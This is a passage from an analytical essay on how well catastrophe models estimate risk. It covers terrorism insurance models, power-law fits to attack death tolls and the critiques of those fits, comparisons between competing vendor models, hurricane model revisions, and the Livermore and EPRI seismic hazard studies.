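| Lists of targets and attack types | Catalogues of past attacks | Items that nobody thought to include |
| Choice of target and method | Attacks in other countries | Attackers there may behave differently |
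| Attempts and interceptions | Arrests, court papers and successful attacks | Few cases, and some plots stay secret |

The top two rows involve ordinary engineering and bookkeeping. Engineers can compare a model's calculated damage with the damage measured after accidental or deliberate explosions, and they can test walls and windows separately. In 2022 Verisk, another vendor, argued for validating its terrorism model this way, one component at a time.

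Making these parts more accurate has a limited effect on the average annual loss. If the calculated loss from the large attack in the example were twice the true figure, correcting it would lower the average by 19 percent. An error earlier in the chain can have a much larger effect. Estimating how large an attack could become is a separate problem.

### Where attackers strike

By 2006, RMS had a catalogue of more than 24,000 terrorist events, including 1,000 attacks with car bombs or worse since September 2001. Ulrich reported that about 45 percent of the large jihadist attacks were in a country's political or economic capital, and two thirds were in one of its top five cities. RMS applied this pattern to the United States, which put far more of the modelled risk in cities such as New York, Washington, Chicago and Los Angeles than population alone would have.

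A thousand attacks is a much larger sample than the United States could supply, but using it means pooling across sites again, which works only if attackers in America choose targets the way attackers elsewhere do. Gordon Woo, who worked on catastrophes at RMS, gave Congress some evidence on this point in *Testimony on Terrorism Insurance Risk Modeling* (2013). He listed five bomb plots against major commercial buildings in the United States since 2001. Three of them, close to two thirds, were aimed at New York, Washington or Chicago. The other two, in Dallas and Portland, were FBI sting operations. Five plots are far too few to confirm the pattern, since three out of five is consistent with a true share between about 15 and 95 percent.

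There is no pattern to copy for attacks that nobody has carried out, so Ulrich said that RMS had to use "supposition", informed by expert opinion and published material. For one update, RMS commissioned a survey of jihadist websites' material on unconventional weapons. Such a survey can show interest in a weapon, but it is weak evidence that anyone could obtain one.

### What the record of plots can show

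Woo claimed that by 2013 terrorism models had reached a level of "capability, validation and maturity" that justified giving them more weight in the debate over TRIA, and that experience had doubled since Congress last renewed the law in 2007. He also argued that the security services stop most plots, and stop large ones most reliably, because each extra member's friends, relatives or phone calls can give the plot away. Since a catastrophic attack usually needs many people, he concluded that such attacks would rarely succeed.

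RMS put the chance that the authorities stop a plot at 26 percent for one person, 46 percent for two, 70 percent for four and 95 percent for ten. Woo described the calculation as multiplying together the chances that each outside contact fails to expose the plot. A very simple version of that rule reproduces every figure he gave, from one member to ten, to within about one percentage point:

q = 1 − 0.74ⁿ,

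where n is the number of plotters. In other words, each member has a 74 percent chance of not giving the plot away, independently of the others. The ten figures therefore amount to a single estimate and an assumption of independence.

That assumption resembles the one about the two reactor pumps, except that here it can make the danger look either smaller or larger. Woo pointed out that the Boston bombers were brothers, so word might leak through only one family. Their chance of being stopped was probably closer to the 26 percent for one plotter than to the 46 percent for two.

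Small errors in the single estimate compound as plots grow. If each member had an 85 percent chance of not giving the plot away, a ten-person plot would escape detection 20 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. In the example, the large downtown attack would then happen about once in 1,000 years instead of once in 4,000, and the average annual loss would rise from $1.3 million to $3.3 million.

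The known plots are weak evidence for choosing between these two possibilities. Woo described two large ones that the authorities stopped. Dhiren Barot and seven accomplices planned attacks on buildings in New York and Washington that might have cost insurers about $10 billion, and seven people plotted against the Sears Tower in Chicago. The chance that both plots would fail was 80 percent if the 74 percent figure is right and 49 percent if the true figure is 85 percent, so the two interceptions are only 1.6 times as likely under RMS's estimate. Woo also cited Osama bin Laden's instruction that plots against the United States should involve no more than ten people. This is good evidence that bin Laden worried about the same problem, but he could have given the same advice if ten people had a 20 percent chance of escaping.

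The annual frequency of attacks is also less certain than Woo suggested when he called it "quite narrowly bounded". By his count, the authorities failed to stop three major plotters in the United States between September 2001 and the Boston bombing, which was the fourth case in 12 years. If such attacks arrive independently at a constant rate, four cases are consistent with anything from one in 11 years to one in 14 months. The first three bombs, two on aircraft and one in Times Square, did not explode as planned, and Woo thought an attack like Boston's was unlikely to cause large insurance payouts, so those years had no catastrophic losses. Extending a record without such losses from 6 years to 12 lowers the upper limit on their frequency only from one in 2 years to one in 4.

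Modelers can count failed plots as well as successful attacks, much as reactor analysts count near misses, but the extra cases add less information than they seem to. If the authorities know of 20 plots in ten years and stopped 17 of them, there were 2 attempts a year with a 15 percent chance of success, or 0.3 successful attacks a year. If they also stopped 20 plots that they kept secret, there were 4 attempts a year with a 7.5 percent chance of success, which is again 0.3. The additional plots raise the number of attempts and the interception rate together, so the frequency of successful attacks doesn't change. Counting FBI stings has the same effect, whether or not the suspects would have managed to build a bomb on their own.

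The secret plots do matter to a forecast if conditions change. If the interception rate fell by ten percentage points, the first set of figures would imply 0.5 successful attacks a year and the second 0.7. This case is important because Woo describes terrorism insurance as insurance "against the failure of counter-terrorism". Ulrich said that RMS had no access to classified information and would have liked to know how many plots the intelligence services had secretly stopped. He added that summary numbers would be enough, and that most of the important facts become public in time.

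RMS forecast the number of attacks for the next twelve months and for longer periods, such as five years. It could have tested its estimates more rigorously, without secret information, by comparing those forecasts with the plots that later came to light, as CSEP does for earthquakes. Neither Ulrich nor Woo mentioned such a comparison to Congress.

The Congressional Budget Office nevertheless used the RMS model to study TRIA. RMS, which favoured renewing the law, told Congress that insurers carried over 80 percent of terrorism risk, measured by average annual loss. The government pays under TRIA only when losses are extreme, so the insurers' share could be as low as 50 percent if extreme attacks were four times as frequent as RMS estimated.

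### Opponents who can respond

Unlike an earthquake, a terrorist can respond to a strengthened building by choosing another target. Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox argued in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011) that this difference undermines the use of reactor-style risk assessment for terrorism.

Suppose attackers aim three of every four attacks at one downtown and the fourth at another, and that every attack succeeds. The first downtown then installs barriers that stop half of the attacks there. An analyst who keeps the old target probabilities will expect 2.5 successes in every four attacks. If attackers instead aim three of every four attacks at the second downtown, 3.5 will succeed, and the second downtown will face three times its former risk although nothing there has changed. A published estimate can also change which targets attackers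 choose. If officials remove guards from a building because an analyst rated it an unlikely target, attackers may find it more attractive.

Brown and Cox's deeper objection is that attackers may know things the analyst does not. Suppose each of ten buildings has an independent 10 percent chance of having a serious security gap. An expert who doesn't know which ones have gaps will correctly say that an attack on any given building has a 10 percent chance of success. Attackers who can find the gaps before choosing a target will succeed whenever at least one building has a gap, which is 65 percent of the time. The expert's probabilities are calibrated, but using them to predict how often attacks succeed gives a figure more than six times too low.

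The modellers replied that they do allow for this. Ulrich told Congress that RMS used game theory to model how attackers would change their targets and methods when defences improved. RMS also updated the model every year, and clients could run it under alternative outlooks to see how much the results changed. Woo added that the authorities also adapt, hardening targets and recruiting informants after an attack, so a wave of successful attacks in a single year is very unlikely. By contrast, six hurricanes, including Katrina, struck the United States in 2005.

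This answers the example of the two downtowns well, because a game-theoretic model would move some of the risk to the second city. It answers the example of the ten buildings less well, because modellers have to specify what attackers value and know, and for both they rely on published material and expert judgement. Woo's comparison with hurricanes is convincing for a long series of attacks, but an insurer could fail after one.

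### What insurers do when they doubt the probabilities

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that insurers had limited confidence in terrorism models. The National Research Council's 2010 *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* judged similar work inside government more harshly. It accepted the department's basic framework, which combines threat, vulnerability and consequences. But apart from the analysis of natural disasters, it found none of the department's methods adequate for supporting decisions, because their validity and reliability were untested. Insurers' commercial models, which the Council did not review, have the same structure and rely on the same kinds of judgement about threats.

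Ulrich said that insurers manage hurricanes and earthquakes mainly with probabilities, but that terrorism changes too quickly for this and needs two other methods as well.

One approach is for an insurer to limit how much it insures in any small area. Ulrich gives the example of a $500 million cap, across all types of policy, within any circle of 400 metres' radius. An underwriter needs only addresses and insured values to apply it.

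The other method is to choose a fixed scenario, such as a truck bomb of a given size, and calculate the loss if it went off at each possible location. The company might require that this attack cost it no more than $100 million anywhere in the country. An attack that destroyed a fifth of the insured value in a full $500 million circle would just reach that limit. This method uses the damage and insured-loss parts of the model, which are best supported by evidence, and leaves out the frequency of attacks.

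Both methods still depend on some judgement about likelihood. Ulrich explained that companies usually pick a large conventional bomb because it is relatively likely and would cause a big loss, so choosing the scenario already involves a rough ranking of attacks. A 400-metre circle is a sensible limit for a bomb but not for a weapon that contaminates a whole district. An insurer with $500 million in each of four neighbouring circles could obey the rule and still lose $2 billion to such a weapon. Neither method is enough to set a premium, since any price implies a frequency of attacks.

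Woo objected that insurers who ignore probabilities will offer too little cover. He argued that if companies set their limits in Manhattan by imagining a rare magnitude 7 earthquake, they would sell much less earthquake insurance there than they do. Some prominent districts already had too little terrorism cover, and he thought estimates that included each scenario's likelihood might persuade insurers to provide more.

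His argument is reasonable where the probabilities are reliable. Seismologists can check an estimate for Manhattan against centuries of earthquake reports and many instrumental records of small earthquakes, and faults, unlike terrorists, do not try to avoid detection. But an insurer that raised its limit in the downtown example because a $2 billion loss should happen only once in 4,000 years would be relying on an estimate that falls to once in 1,000 years if each plotter is slightly better at keeping a secret.

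## Can many small attacks predict how often a very large one occurs?

RMS calculated the frequency of catastrophic attacks from what attackers want and how well they keep secrets, though it had little evidence about either. Some statisticians ignore motives and fit a curve to the death tolls of thousands of attacks that killed a few people or a few dozen. They then extend the curve to estimate how often attacks kill thousands. Seismologists similarly use small earthquakes to estimate the frequency of large ones.

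The usual curve is a power law. Above some threshold m, the share of attacks that kill at least x people is

(x/m)^(−(a−1)),

where the exponent a determines how quickly larger attacks become rarer. If m is 10 and a is 2.4, each tenfold increase in deaths makes attacks 25 times rarer. Out of 1,000 attacks that kill at least 10 people, about 40 kill at least 100, and one or two kill at least 1,000.

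A power-law distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that very large events are rare but far more likely than under a bell curve. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) illustrates the difference with people's heights, which follow a bell curve. If Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average, 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

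### Fitting the curve

The standard recipe comes from Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*. For n attacks above the threshold, the estimated exponent is

a = 1 + n / [ln(x₁/m) + ln(x₂/m) + … + ln(xₙ/m)],

with a standard error of about (a − 1)/√n. Suppose five attacks killed 12, 15, 20, 30 and 50 people, and m is 10. The logarithms add up to 3.99, so a is 2.25, give or take 0.56. (A slightly different formula is more accurate for whole numbers such as deaths.) Researchers used to draw a straight line through the data on a logarithmic graph instead. In one test on artificial data with a true exponent of 2.5, that method gave estimates as low as 1.2.

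To choose the threshold, the analyst tries many values and keeps the one where the fitted curve is closest to the data. A threshold that is too low includes small attacks that do not follow the power law, and one that is too high discards useful data. The analyst then simulates many data sets from the fitted curve. If more than a tenth of them match the curve worse than the real data do, the power law is plausible.

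Finally, the analyst compares how probable the data are under the power law and under other heavy-tailed curves, such as the log-normal and the stretched exponential. These two curves eventually fall faster than a power law but can look almost identical to one over the range of the data.

### Forty years of attacks

The 2007 terrorism study covered 9,101 deadly attacks between 1968 and June 2006. The data came from the Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism, whose database builds on RAND Corporation records. The exponent for deaths was 2.38, with a standard error of 0.06, based on the 547 attacks that killed at least 12 people.

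The researchers also fitted separate curves by weapon and by whether the country belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The table gives these results for casualties (deaths plus injuries).

| Type of attack | Number of attacks | Exponent | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| In OECD countries | 1,244 | 2.02 | 13 |
| In other countries | 9,634 | 2.51 | 47 |
| Chemical or biological | 19 | 1.5 | 1 |
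| Fire | 133 | 1.9 | 2 |
| Firearms | 4,603 | 2.37 | 5 |
| Explosives | 4,869 | 2.52 | 49 |
| Knives | 254 | 2.6 | 3 |
| Other or unknown | 1,000 | 2.17 | 5 |

Clauset and colleagues concluded that small and large attacks did not differ fundamentally, so severe ones needed no special explanation. Every group of attacks fit a power law reasonably well, but the exponents differ enough to affect extrapolation to larger attacks. Attacks with ten times the casualties are about 10 times rarer in OECD countries and about 32 times rarer elsewhere.

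### Was 11 September an outlier?

The attack on New York on 11 September 2001 killed 2,749 people according to the database, more than five times as many as the next largest attack. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) asked how surprising an attack of that size was, given all the other attacks.

They took 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007 and removed the New York attack so it could not influence the answer. They then drew thousands of random samples from the remaining attacks, fitted a curve to each, and calculated the chance of at least one attack as large as the New York attack in 40 years. This procedure, called bootstrapping, shows how much the answer depends on which attacks happen to be in the data.

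| Curve | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, threshold estimated | 35% | 18–67% |
| Power law, threshold of 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

Clauset and Woodard reported a chance of 11 to 35 percent. That range covers the best estimates from different curves, and the intervals around them run from 6 to 67 percent. They could not tell from the data which curve was right. When they used the Global Terrorism Database, which defines terrorism more broadly, the power law gave 53 percent, with an interval from 12 to 85 percent.

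They would have called the attack an outlier only if its estimated probability had been below about 1 percent. All the estimates are well above that, so their conclusion that it was not a statistical fluke is much better supported than any single estimate. But an insurer needs a specific probability, and a premium based on 35 percent would be about three times one based on 11 percent.

The problem is worse for an insurer interested only in rich countries. Clauset and Woodard estimated the chance at 3 percent when they fitted all deadly attacks in OECD countries, but at 23 percent when they fitted only those with at least 10 deaths.

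### A small change in the exponent

The 40 years of data include about 1,000 attacks that each killed at least 10 people. For 1,000 such attacks, the table shows how the chance that at least one kills 2,750 or more people depends on the exponent.

| Exponent | Expected number of such attacks | Chance of at least one | Average deaths per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 1.18 | 69% | 60 |
| 2.4 | 0.38 | 32% | 35 |
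| 2.6 | 0.13 | 12% | 27 |

With 1,000 attacks and an estimated exponent of 2.4, the standard error is 0.04, so the true exponent is probably between 2.31 and 2.49. The chance of a very large attack is 47 percent at the lower exponent and 21 percent at the higher one. This range assumes that attack sizes follow a power law and that the threshold is correct. In Clauset and Woodard's bootstrap, 15 percent of the samples produced a threshold of 4 or 5 deaths instead of about 10, and those samples had an average exponent of 2.21.

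The exponent also affects the average loss, which determines the premium. With an exponent of 2.2, about a third of all expected deaths come from attacks that kill 2,750 or more. An insurer whose records contained no such attack would calculate an average of about 40 deaths per attack instead of 60.

### What the critics said

The journal published six responses to Clauset and Woodard, all titled *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*. Reich and Porter (2013) wrote the most damaging one. They fitted a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard curve for extremes that includes the power law as a special case. Its extra parameter allows the tail to be light or even to end at a maximum.

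| Attacks used | Number | Chance of an attack like 11 September |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 deaths | 853 | 9% |
| More than 50 deaths | 102 | 1% |
| More than 100 deaths | 33 | nearly 0 |

Reich and Porter thought the threshold of 10 was too low and let the more common attacks distort the estimate for the rarest ones. They doubted that 853 events were comparable to 9/11. They compared the approach to using thunderstorms to predict extreme rain in the southern United States, where tropical storms cause most of the extremes.

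Mohler (2013) made a similar objection about bombings, the type of attack that Clauset and Woodard had found most likely to kill so many. The power law fitted the 40 to 50 deadliest bombings poorly, and the method for choosing the threshold gives those bombings little influence. When he let the exponent change at 80 deaths, the estimated chance fell from 37 percent to about 4 percent.

Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the bootstrap on artificial data for which they knew the true probability. In two of their six set-ups, intervals that should have contained it 90 percent of the time did so only 64 and 71 percent of the time. Even the wide intervals above may therefore be too narrow.

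In a rejoinder, Clauset and Woodard (2013) warned that flexible curves can overfit, especially when a higher threshold leaves fewer attacks. Reich and Porter's estimate of nearly zero rests on only 33 attacks. The larger attacks also don't clearly contradict the power law. With an exponent of 2.4, we would expect about 102 attacks with more than 50 deaths and 39 with more than 100. Excluding 11 September, there were 102 and 33, and a shortfall of six could easily be chance.

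Clauset and Woodard also argued that the power law deserved some priority because it was the only one of these curves with a published explanation of why terrorist attacks would follow it. The 2007 study proposed that longer planning allows a deadlier attack but gives the authorities more time to stop it. Suppose each extra month of planning doubles the potential deaths, and 38 percent of plots survive each month. Attacks twice as deadly are then 0.38 times as common, which is a power law with an exponent of 2.4.

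This shows how a power law could arise, but nobody has measured either rate. The explanation also assumes that planning makes an attack deadlier only up to some limit, so the power law can't predict how often attacks beyond that limit occur. *Patterns in Conflict Dynamics in Yemen and Syria* (2026) relies even more heavily on theory. It fits only power laws, citing a model of armed groups that merge and split, and does not examine how well the power laws fit.

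### The forecast for 2012–2021

Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of another attack as deadly as the one on New York, anywhere in the world, between 2012 and 2021. They used three scenarios for the number of deadly attacks.

| Scenario | Deadly attacks per year | Log-normal | Stretched exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 400 | 4% | 7% | 12% |
| Status quo | 2,000 | 19% | 31% | 46% |
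| Pessimistic | 10,000 | 64% | 82% | 94% |

No single attack in that decade killed as many people, and none has since. Under the status quo scenario, the power law gave a 54 percent chance of no such attack in the forecast decade, and the log-normal gave 81 percent. That outcome was therefore only 1.5 times as likely under the log-normal, which is weak evidence for choosing between them. Extending the same rates to October 2026 raises the ratio to 1.8.

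Under the pessimistic scenario, the power law gave only a 6 percent chance of a quiet decade, so it would look much worse. The public RAND database ends in 2009, so we can't use it to check which scenario came true. The Institute for Economics and Peace's *Global Terrorism Index* has recorded over 66,000 incidents since 2007, or about 3,500 a year, including attacks that killed nobody. That rate suggests the status quo scenario was closest. But databases differ greatly. For roughly the same four decades, the Global Terrorism Database has 38,255 deadly attacks, nearly three times as many as the RAND data.

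The result also depends on what counts as one attack. Schoenberg (2013) noted in his response that it can be hard to tell where one terrorist event ends and another begins, or to separate terrorism from war. In August 2014 Islamic State killed Yazidis around Sinjar in Iraq over several days. Some estimates of the deaths are around 3,000, which would have fulfilled the forecast if the killings were counted as one attack. The 2007 study's database counted each location separately, so it would have split the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people, into many attacks.

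### Do small and large attacks come from the same process?

Extrapolating from small earthquakes to large ones is reasonable partly because the same physical process produces both. *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (2009) compares terrorism to earthquakes in this respect. The best evidence for the comparison is that the power law relating the size and frequency of attacks persisted for four decades, despite the end of the Cold War and the spread of suicide attacks.

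But most attacks in the data happened in conditions very different from those that concern an American insurer. Only 1 percent of deaths from terrorism in 2025 occurred outside countries affected by conflict, according to ReliefWeb. In the West, lone attackers carried out 93 percent of fatal attacks over the past five years, according to the Institute for Economics and Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026 Briefing*. A militia attacking a village in a war zone has different resources and faces different obstacles than a lone gunman in a Western city.

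A mixture of processes can also look like a single power law. Suppose 980 of 1,000 attacks follow a power law with an exponent of 2.6, and the other 20 use a new method and follow one with an exponent of 1.5. Fitting one curve to all 1,000 gives an exponent of about 2.53 and a 17 percent chance that at least one attack kills 2,750 or more people. The true chance is 74 percent, almost entirely because of the 20 new attacks. The error would be hard to detect from the data, since the fitted curve implies 29 attacks with at least 100 deaths and the true average is 31.

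Attacks that use new methods are therefore the hardest to predict from past attacks. The 2001 hijackers used airliners as weapons, and the database put their attack in the category "other". Clauset and Woodard estimated a 5.5 percent chance of such a large attack from that category, with an interval from 0 to 24 percent. Mohler thought the attack was more likely to be an outlier when compared only with others in its category.

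There is even less evidence on chemical and biological weapons. The 2007 exponent of 1.5 comes from 19 attacks. The largest was the release of sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and its casualty figure in the database is exaggerated. For a weapon that terrorists have never used, such as a nuclear bomb, there are no small attacks to extrapolate from. Records of bombings and shootings can't substitute for them, because the obstacles to obtaining the weapon are different.

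Cyber insurers face the same question. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) notes that one data set of cyber catastrophes has only six events from the past decade, too few to fit any curve. It adds smaller losses and assumes that they follow the same distribution as the catastrophes. The smaller losses can show that a power law is plausible at their own scale, but only large losses can test whether it also holds for catastrophes. A virus that spreads through software used by thousands of companies may behave very differently from a break-in at one company.

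### Is the rate stable?

Extrapolation also needs a reasonably stable number of attacks. The number of deadly attacks in the RAND data rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, mostly because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Since 2007, deaths from terrorism have fallen by 99 percent in Iraq and 95 percent in Afghanistan. Over the same period, the Sahel region of Africa's share of the world's terrorism deaths rose from less than 1 percent to more than half.

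*Bayesian Modelling of Nonstationary Extreme Values Using a Nonparametric Hawkes Process* (2026) fits the RAND data with a model in which the rate of extreme events changes over time. This describes the past better than a constant rate does, but a forecaster still has to guess when the next war will start. Mohler found that uncertainty about the number of attacks affected the 2012–2021 forecast more than the choice of curve. He forecast 1,000 to 3,000 attacks with at least 10 deaths, which, with an exponent of 2.4, gives a 32 to 68 percent chance of at least one attack on the scale of 9/11.

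White (2013) gave a simpler example of how rates of rare human acts can change. Three American presidents were assassinated between 1865 and 1901. A forecaster in 1902 who relied on the previous 40 years would have expected about five more assassinations in the twentieth century, but there was only one.

The exponent may also change over time. In the 2007 study it was around 2 until 1998 and around 2.5 afterwards, which would reduce the chance in the 1,000-attack example from 97 to 20 percent. The researchers attributed the shift largely to the database, which began to include many more domestic attacks in 1998. If they are right, the earlier exponent was biased and the later one is more useful. But an analyst who has only the numbers can't tell a change in terrorism from a change in record-keeping.

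### Is there a largest possible attack?

A power law has no maximum. Mohler calculated that, with an exponent of 2.4, there was a 5 percent chance that the deadliest of 994 attacks would kill at least 12,000 people and a 1 percent chance that it would kill at least 37,000. He asked whether an attack with a knife or a gun could ever kill that many people. If not, the power law must stop holding above some death toll for those weapons.

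A limit on deaths per attack makes little difference if it is far above the event of interest. In the 1,000-attack example, a limit of 10,000 deaths reduces the chance of an attack that kills 2,750 or more from 32 to 27 percent, a limit of 5,000 reduces it to 20 percent, and a limit below 2,750 reduces it to zero. For a bomb, engineers can estimate the limit from the size of the explosion and the number of people nearby, which is better evidence than the curve.

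The statistician Pasquale Cirillo and the risk theorist Nassim Taleb dealt with the same problem for wars in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015). A war cannot kill more people than are alive, so its deaths have a maximum, H. For a war with y deaths and a lower threshold L, they calculated

z = L − H ln[(H − y)/(H − L)].

For wars with a death toll y far below the maximum H, the transformed toll z is almost the same as y, but z grows without limit as y approaches H. They could therefore fit a heavy-tailed curve to z and convert the result back into deaths. The resulting average was much higher than the average of the recorded wars, because even a record of about two thousand years is likely to miss the worst ones.

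Taleb's book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) includes this work and argues that the risk of violent conflict has not been falling. Cirillo and Taleb also found no pattern in the gaps between very large wars, so a long peace is weak evidence that the danger has passed. They were mainly disputing the psychologist Steven Pinker's argument that violence has declined over the centuries. Pinker replied that he had described a fall in past violence and had never claimed that another great war was impossible.

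Other statisticians have questioned whether the record is so uninformative. In 2020 Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård used the whole distribution of battle deaths in wars between states, not only the largest wars, and found evidence that wars became less deadly at some point after the Second World War. Including smaller wars gave them more data, but it assumes that those wars are informative about the largest ones, which Reich and Porter questioned for terrorism.

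Cirillo and Taleb's method would help with terrorism only where the maximum possible death toll is well below the world's population. For a truck bomb, it would replace an unlimited tail with one capped at a death toll that engineers could justify. For a deliberately released contagious disease, the maximum might be billions, and the estimate would depend almost entirely on a tail exponent that nobody has the data to calculate.

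## What does disagreement between competing models show?

Different curves fitted to the same terrorist attacks give very different probabilities of another attack as large as 11 September. Similarly, an insurer that licenses two commercial models usually gets two different loss estimates for the same buildings. Comparing rival models is an attractive check because it doesn't require waiting for a catastrophe. It can show that at least one of two widely different estimates is wrong, but it can't rule out that both are wrong when they agree.

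### Three terrorism models

*Assessing the Nature and Role of Terrorism Risk Models* (Mitchell and Silke, 2023) compares the three models insurers commonly use, working from the vendors' technical documents. RMS's model is the most popular, followed by Verisk's Touchstone. The third, Sunstone, is owned by Guy Carpenter, a reinsurance broker. Mitchell works there, but the article criticises Sunstone at least as much as the other two.

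| | RMS | Touchstone | Sunstone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible targets | About 7,000 | About 300,000 | About 1.3 million |
| Countries | 7 | United States only | 241 |
| Bombs, in kg of TNT | 272 to 10,000 | 226 to 23,000 | Under 25 to 10,000 |
| Shootings | No | No | Yes |
| Damage from a bomb | Depends on each building's height, age, construction and use | Depends on construction, use and the density of the surrounding city | Depends only on distance |
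| Likelihood of each attack | Past attacks, difficulty and interception rates, then city and type of target | Structured polling of counter-terrorism specialists, plus past attacks | Past attacks, with recent ones weighted most, then an expert adjustment of up to 20% |

The choice of targets and attacks matters most for an insurer with many ordinary properties. Sunstone includes small attacks on minor targets, so it produces regular, modest losses. RMS and Verisk leave out bombs below about 200 kilograms because they consider such bombs unlikely to cause catastrophic property damage. Much of the resulting gap between the models' totals comes from covering different events.

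For a single office tower in Manhattan, the damage method matters more. Sunstone assigns the same percentage loss to a steel tower and a brick house at the same distance from a bomb, and does not account for buildings collapsing. The models also differ greatly in the sizes of unconventional weapons they include. RMS's largest sarin release is 1,000 kilograms and Touchstone's is 100. RMS's largest nuclear bomb is 5 kilotons. Touchstone's is 50 kilotons and would cause blast damage over an area nearly five times as large. Mitchell and Silke thought all of these sizes were difficult to justify.

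The estimated frequency of attacks depends on other choices, such as how much weight to give older attacks. According to a 2014 document, Sunstone gives an attack a weight of 65 percent if it happened in the past five years, 25 percent if it happened five to ten years ago, 8 percent up to 25 years, and 2 percent after that. If Guy Carpenter still uses these weights, the weight of the 11 September attacks will fall from 8 to 2 percent at the next annual update, because they are now more than 25 years old.

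Mitchell and Silke concluded that these choices lead to significantly different projected losses. They did not run the models on the same set of buildings, which they listed as the next step, so their comparison shows where to expect the models to differ but not by how much. They also found that all three vendors start from records of past attacks, such as the Global Terrorism Database, and then apply expert opinion. Those records mostly contain attacks that succeeded to some degree.

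### A hurricane model that changed by half

Hurricane insurance offers better numbers, because two versions of one vendor's model gave very different results. In February 2011, RMS released version 11 of its US hurricane model. The new version raised the estimate of the industry-wide loss expected once in 100 years by about 50 percent, according to Nakada (2011), in *The impact of RMS v11 on ILS*. Expected losses on insurance-linked securities, which pass disaster risk to investors, doubled on average.

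The change varied greatly from place to place. RMS told a Louisiana insurance commission that average annual wind losses there had risen by 50 percent (minutes, LPCIC 2011). In Florida the statewide increase was only 6.5 percent because estimates fell in some coastal areas, such as Miami-Dade (Insurance Journal 2011). The broker Marsh expected most changes to be between 20 and 100 percent, with extremes from a 50 percent fall to a 300 percent rise (Leader's Edge 2011).

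After analysing billions of dollars in claims, RMS raised its estimates of inland wind damage, partly because it thought storms weakened more slowly after landfall. The revision showed how heavily the old estimates had depended on assumptions about inland wind. Insurers with mostly inland property had the most to learn from consulting a second model.

RMS also checked version 11 against industry losses from more than 20 hurricanes since 1985, according to PropertyCasualty360's *RMS Releases Latest U.S. Hurricane Models* (2011). This is good evidence about ordinary hurricanes. But a 26-year period has only a 23 percent chance of including a loss at or above the 100-year level, so the check could hardly confirm the 100-year figure, which had risen by half.

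RMS and AIR, the company behind Touchstone, both revised their models. AIR had released a new hurricane model in June 2010. Across Guy Carpenter's clients, it changed estimates of average annual losses by −21 to +62 percent, according to GC Capital Ideas' *2011 Reinsurance Renewal Rates* (2011).

### Bending and blending

Insurers and reinsurers seldom use a vendor's figure without adjusting it. Several reinsurers used RMS's early indications to change their prices before version 11 came out. GC Capital Ideas called this risky, because the change for an individual insurer could differ from the industry figure by more than 100 percentage points. Many reinsurers also said they had already allowed for several of the factors behind the increase. That may help explain why version 11 affected January 2012 contracts less than expected, as PropertyCasualty360's *RMS Version 11.0 Impact on Jan. 1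 Renewal Rates* (2012) reported.

A Guy Carpenter modeller told Evans (2018) that companies usually "bend or blend". Bending means changing parts of one model. An insurer might keep model A's damage calculations but multiply its hurricane frequencies until they match model B's. Blending means combining the results of several models. Calder, Couper and Lo (2013) wrote in *Catastrophe Model Blending* that the motive for blending is significant uncertainty and a perception that the models are not very accurate.

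Suppose model A predicts a loss above $200 million once in 1,000 years and model B predicts a loss that large once in 100 years. Guy Carpenter's *Managing Catastrophe Model Uncertainty, Issues and Challenges* (2011) lists several ways to blend such results by averaging them, and they give very different answers.

| What the insurer averages | Blended return period |
|---|---|
| Annual frequencies | 182 years |
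| Annual frequencies, using the geometric mean | 316 years |
| Return periods | 550 years |

An insurer who thinks two models are equally likely to be right should average their frequencies, as seismologists do with the branches of a logic tree. The geometric mean instead takes the square root of the frequencies' product, a step in the *Reactor Safety Study* that the Lewis group ridiculed. Insurers must also decide how much weight to give each model, and in 2011 Guy Carpenter considered the best way to do this unresolved.

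Blending makes prices steadier when a vendor revises its model. If two equally weighted models give the same estimate and one estimate then rises by 50 percent, the blend rises by only 25 percent. This helps an insurer budget, but it is not evidence that the blend is more accurate.

### Two studies of the same nuclear sites

In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated the earthquake hazard at 69 nuclear plant sites east of the Rocky Mountains for the NRC. The NRC recommended that the industry do an independent study, and EPRI, the utilities' research institute, covered 56 of the same sites. Both studies used PSHA and formal expert elicitation, but their mean hazard estimates differed significantly at most sites. Their medians were much closer.

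The mean of expert estimates can differ greatly from the median when one expert holds an extreme view. Suppose four experts think that strong shaking happens once in 100,000 years at a site and a fifth thinks it happens once in 1,000. The median annual probability is 1 in 100,000, but the mean is about 1 in 4,800, almost entirely because of the fifth expert's estimate.

The Livermore team was especially exposed to this problem. It paired the views of each of its 11 experts on earthquake sources with those of each of its 5 experts on ground motion, so a single ground-motion expert affected a fifth of the results. EPRI instead put its earthquake specialists into six teams, and its analysts chose and weighted the ground-motion models themselves.

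*Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* (Sobel, NRC, 1994) describes another flaw. The Gutenberg–Richter relation is a straight line on a logarithmic graph, log N = a − bm, where N is the number of earthquakes a year above magnitude m. Livermore had asked the experts, by questionnaire, for a and b and the uncertainty in each.

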